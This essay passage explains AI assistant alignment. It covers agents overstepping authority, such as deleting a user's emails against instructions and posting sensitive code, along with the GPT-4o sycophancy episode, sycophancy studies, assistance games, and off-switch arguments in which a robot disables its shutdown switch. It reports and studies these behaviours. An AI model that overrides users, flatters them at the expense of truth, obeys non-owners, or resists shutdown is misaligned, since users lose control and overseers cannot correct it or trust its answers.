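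In a better-known incident from February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) explains that the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory. This was a different kind of failure, because Yue had said what she meant and a more complete instruction wouldn't have helped.

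SmarterArticles also describes a test of how often agents exceed the authority their users gave them. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina gave agents 286 everyday tasks, each with a permitted and a forbidden way to proceed. In one of the real cases on which the tasks were based, an agent had permission to consult a developer forum about an error. It posted a reply under the user's name that included sensitive code.

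Agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to exceed their authority, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. Agents also exceeded it more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vaguely worded request, than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6%).

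### User approval and the GPT-4o update

A designer who can't write down what each user wants can instead ask users whether they liked what they got. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this feedback more influence in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when honest criticism would have served them better. It also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

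OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

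Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up from 90%. If the thumbs-up rate is added to the main score with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05. With a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.50 to 1.40, so the choice of weight can change the ranking even if both signals are correct.

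OpenAI checked the model in several ways before launching it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI followed the users' reactions despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

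The update reached users on April 24 and 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give expert testers more say, let volunteers try models early, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. According to a note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

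Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, since people may come to regret advice they liked at first. But someone can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who never disagrees with them.

### How sycophantic assistants are now

The problem didn't end with that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

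Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who got a non-sycophantic chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that went by these ratings would choose the chatbot that gave worse advice.

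Newer models still give way under pressure. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken belief, never gives in and brings up a new argument on every turn. The conversations started from 100 questions that assumed something false and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's mistaken belief as true:

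| | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The figures for false facts also include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, which may have biased its result.

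Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that stoplights detect cars by sensing metal, but on turn 12 it agreed with the user that stoplights weigh cars. In its written reasoning for that turn, it called this agreement a lie. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analyzed.

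#### Does approval reward more and more flattery?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. After a simulated user had repeatedly challenged it, the model's final answers were correct on 81.9% of questions when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% when it had no special instructions, and 8.7% when it was told to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. Without any pressure, all the versions did about equally well.

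In a separate study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day work week with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and for trust (3.73 against 4.26). The accuracy scores came from different conversations, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement.

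The highly agreeable version got no better ratings than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also found that people don't always want more flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and some consulted a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

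The ordinary chatbot also had benefits. It brought the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them apart. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the flattery and still pick up useful information. Their result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' because Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with getting no advice, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots.

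Approval therefore seems to peak at roughly the level of sycophancy current models already show. A company that maximizes approval has little reason to make its assistant either more flattering or more honest.

### Russell's alternative

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for a machine with no fixed performance measure. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

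An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. In the simplest version, one person and one machine share a score, but only the person knows how to calculate it. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. Everything the person does counts as evidence, including commands, corrections and doing nothing. The person can also teach the machine on purpose, for example by moving one meeting themselves to show when they prefer to meet.

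Here, unlike in the standard model, the machine should consider what the user probably assumed when giving a command. Rohin Shah, summarizing Russell's book *Human Compatible*, gives the example of someone who asks for a cup of coffee. They probably believe they can get coffee nearby at a reasonable price. If the nearest café is hundreds of miles away, the machine should check with them instead of setting off.

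The shared score is complete and correct by definition, because it is whatever the person wants, but the machine can't calculate it. Russell's proposal therefore moves the difficulty from writing a measure to inferring what a person wants from their behavior.

This approach also partly protects attributes that nobody has mentioned. A machine that is uncertain how much something matters to the person will generally try not to change it. It can still help by giving the person more options. An assistant with very little information about its user might draft a reply without sending it, or suggest three possible new times without moving the meeting.

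Critics have asked whose values Russell would put into the machine. Russell, quoted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, answers that a machine could learn a separate model of preferences for each of the billions of people on Earth. He points out that Facebook already keeps more than two billion profiles. But the research on X's feed shows that a profile that predicts what someone will click on isn't a model of what they want.

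### When to ask

Suppose an assistant thinks its user probably wants a meeting moved. Moving it is worth 10 points if the user wants this and −50 if not. Leaving the meeting alone is worth 0. The assistant can also ask first, which costs 2 points because it interrupts the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the meeting moved, the expected scores are:

act: 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

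ask: 10p − 2

When the assistant asks, it moves the meeting only if the answer is yes, so it never loses the 50 points.

| Probability that the user wants the move | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −44 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −20 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 96% | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 7.9 | 0 |

At 90%, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still. The assistant should act without asking above 96%, and should neither act nor ask below 20%.

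The choice between acting and asking doesn't depend on the 10 points, because the user gets those either way if they want the move. It depends on whether the expected loss from a mistake, 50(1 − p), is more than the 2 points that asking costs. If a mistake costs L and a question costs k, acting is better than asking when:

p > 1 − k/L

The −50 and the 2 therefore express how bad a mistake and an interruption are relative to the benefit of a wanted move, and somebody has to supply them. If the meeting is with an important client and a mistake loses 500 points, the assistant needs to be 99.6% sure before moving it without asking. If the user is giving a speech and an interruption loses 20 points, asking is never worthwhile, because it loses more than the 10 points a wanted move would gain. The assistant should then move the meeting only if it is more than 83% sure. It can also treat these numbers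 as uncertain and learn them from the user, but it needs starting values to decide whether to ask its first question.

The number of points lost also depends on how the assistant asks. It would lose 400 points by asking separately about each of 200 old emails, but far fewer by giving Yue a single list of the emails it proposes to delete, as Yue had asked.

### The off switch

A similar calculation shows when a machine has reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, which Shah summarizes, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot with three options. It can take an action worth u to the person, switch itself off for 0, or wait and let the person decide. The robot doesn't know u, but the person does. A person who always chooses correctly will allow the action if u is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of u and 0.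 On average:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting for the user to decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. In the meeting example, with a 90% chance that the user wants the move, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points if waiting carries no penalty, which is 5 more than the 4 points for acting immediately.

Waiting is never worse in this model, but it isn't always better. If the robot is certain that u is positive, acting immediately is just as good, so nothing in the calculation makes it wait. The result also depends on several assumptions:

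| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The person always makes the right choice | A confident robot may do better by not letting them choose |
| Waiting costs nothing | The robot may act to save time or avoid an interruption |
| The robot's beliefs about the person are reasonable | It may be sure of something false and ignore the switch |
| The game ends once the person has chosen | The robot may gain by disabling the switch for now and learning more |

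Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of what they want. If the assistant is 90% sure and the delay does no harm, waiting for the answer is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting unless the user is wrong more than about 36% of the time. If it is 99% sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.4e and acting is worth 9.4, so the assistant should stop deferring to a user who is wrong more than about 5% of the time. An assistant can therefore be right to overrule a careless user, but if it overestimates its own accuracy or the user's carelessness, it will overrule people who are right.

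The last row of the table is Shah's own objection. A robot that expects to be more useful later might disable the off switch, do nothing harmful for a while, and watch the person until it understands why they wanted to switch it off. Shah doesn't consider this obviously bad, because the robot is only waiting and learning. The robot becomes dangerous if it grows confident in the wrong conclusion.

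### When the assistant misreads its user

Ryan Carey's main objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* is to relying on the machine's beliefs. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) He shows that a machine with a false belief about what the person wants may not obey an instruction to shut down. He argues that a shutdown button should work even when the machine's beliefs are wrong, because it is meant to be a last resort.

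One way to acquire such a belief is to misread what people do. Suppose an assistant has moved three meetings without asking, and its user hasn't complained. It started out thinking the user was equally likely to approve or disapprove of such moves. How much it should learn from the silence depends on how often a user who disapproves would say so:

| Chance that a user who disapproves complains each time | Probability of approval after three silences | Best choice for the next meeting |
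|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.2% | Act without asking |
| 10% | 58% | Ask |

If the user is too busy to check the calendar, the second row is correct. An assistant that assumes the first row is correct will keep moving meetings, and it will become more confident in that assumption as the user stays silent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related problem, which he calls fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about people's preferences, it acts on its best estimate as it would on a fixed objective, and has the same reasons to resist being switched off. Russell accepts that uncertainty which no evidence can reduce is mathematically equivalent to a fixed, average objective. His approach differs in that people keep providing information to the machine while it works, so the objection applies only once that information no longer has any effect.

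Shah replies that both criticisms matter only if the machine has learned the wrong thing. A machine that has learned correctly will have learned, for instance, that people don't want to die, so acting on its best estimate should turn out well. Russell himself answers that a machine should never assign zero probability to any possible preference, and should consider more complicated explanations when simple ones fit people's behavior badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computing.

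These replies are reassuring if the machine learns well, but they don't answer Carey's point that people most need a shutdown button when it has learned badly. The safest response is to build a switch that works whatever the machine believes. Yue couldn't persuade her agent to stop by sending it messages, but she could still stop it from her computer.

### Preferences that change

A user's preferences can also change over time. Someone who asks an assistant in January to keep their mornings free for writing may prefer by June to spend them with friends. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022, their preferences in 2035, or some average of the two.

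Using only the January preferences would hold people to wishes they have outgrown. But if the measure uses whatever they want at the end, the assistant can raise its score by changing what they want. Suppose an assistant keeps booking early meetings until its user stops minding them. The user now approves of the calendar, but the assistant has done nothing the user wanted in January. Changing the user's preferences might even be easier than arranging the calendar well.

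Flattery could work this way too. If the effects that Cheng and colleagues found after a single conversation built up over months, people's satisfaction would partly reflect what the assistant had taught them to enjoy. The experiments were too short to test this.

A possible solution is for the assistant to learn which kinds of change people accept. For example, a user might be happy to change their mind after reading good arguments or trying something new, but not because an assistant wore down their resistance. The assistant would then need a model of how its user wants to be influenced, as well as what they want now. Russell also points out that nobody can simply forbid influence, since experience and the people around us shape most of our preferences.

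### Several people with different wishes

Suppose moving the meeting is worth 10 to the user but makes each of five colleagues worse off by 3. An assistant that serves only its user should move it, but one that counts everyone equally should not, because the total is 10 − 5 × 3 = −5. As with pedestrians and drivers, somebody has to decide how much other people's interests count. They also have to decide whether the user's 10 and a colleague's 3 are in the same units, which nobody can determine from either person's behavior.

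An assistant that considers only its user can harm other people. In an example from Russell's book, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so her assistant arranges for Ivan to be even later. Such assistants would be most useful to people who care least about others, because those people would accept plans that a considerate person would reject. Russell doubts that laws could fully prevent such harm, because a sufficiently capable assistant could find ways to be antisocial without breaking the law.

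An assistant that tried to do as much good as possible, counting everybody equally, might leave its owner to help people in Somalia who need it more, and nobody would buy one. Most people presumably want an assistant like a human secretary, who works for one person but wouldn't sabotage somebody else's day.

Shah is more optimistic than Russell about rules and customs. If everybody has a capable assistant, Ivan's assistant could notice what Harriet's assistant had done, and people could penalize Harriet as they do now. Whether this works depends on whether AI makes it easier to break rules and customs or to catch people breaking them.

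Russell rightly replied to Gardels that anyone who chooses for people with conflicting wishes has to make tradeoffs, and that this applies to a company or the UN as much as to a machine. But an assistant may have to make hundreds of these choices a day, mostly without its user noticing.

Before an assistant can weigh people's interests, it has to know whom it works for. Shapira and colleagues found agents that followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and in some cases disclosed sensitive information. A stranger's request is evidence of what the stranger wants, but an assistant that treats it as a command from its owner is wrong about whom it works for.

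### How much of this exists

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues got the approach to work on a much larger problem. A person builds a structure in a Minecraft-like world of blocks, and the assistant helps without being told what the structure is. It predicts what the person will do next and what they are trying to build, then searches through possible plans, much as AlphaZero does in chess.

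The assistant outperformed ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitating people, and human participants needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This shows that a machine can be useful without knowing the goal in advance, even when there are far too many possible goals to list. But helping with a building is easier than helping with an email to an angry customer, because a building has an exact plan that says which block goes where, the person can easily undo a mistake, and no third party cares how it turns out.

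Commercial assistants still rely mainly on training and written instructions. The agents Shapira and colleagues studied kept a description of their user in a text file, which they could edit as they learned more. They usually asked for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently, yet one disabled its email without being asked. In the terms of the meeting example, the agents asked for instructions when p was high, and one acted when p was low. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them or when to hand it back.

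### Written guidance as an incomplete contract

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of a business using the model, then the user's. It illustrates many of its principles with example conversations. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions but mostly explains what Anthropic wants and why. Anthropic generally favors cultivating good judgment over relying on rules, because rules written in advance can't cover every situation.

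Neither document is a performance measure, because neither assigns a score to every outcome, and no one could calculate from them whether to move a particular meeting. They resemble the incomplete contracts that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. An employment contract doesn't tell a secretary to keep the office email running while protecting a confidential message, because any secretary would know to do that. Custom fills many of the gaps, and courts can settle disputes about the rest. A language model has to fill the gaps from what it has learned about people, and its user may not find out how until afterward.

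A rule such as "always ask before deleting anything" is easy to test, but it would make an assistant ask before deleting an obvious duplicate. Judgment can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but a model relying on it may decide that disabling an email client is a reasonable way to keep a secret. Firm rules therefore make sense where mistakes are serious or irreversible, and judgment makes sense elsewhere. The condition p > 1 − k/L leads to the same conclusion, since a large L means that the assistant should nearly always ask.

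The GPT-4o update shows that filling a gap in the document isn't enough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec already had a section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. But OpenAI's reward signals pushed the model toward sycophancy, and its launch tests didn't check for it. OpenAI also concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" without strong tests to back them up.

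A user can also limit what an assistant is able to do. An instruction not to delete emails can drop out of a model's working memory, but an assistant without permission to delete them can't do so even if it misunderstands the user. Shapira and colleagues note that an owner can let an agent read a calendar without letting it make changes. The assistant then has less to get wrong, like a chess program that can only make legal moves. But it also can't move a meeting, so a user who wants that done has to grant more access and accept some risk of a mistake.
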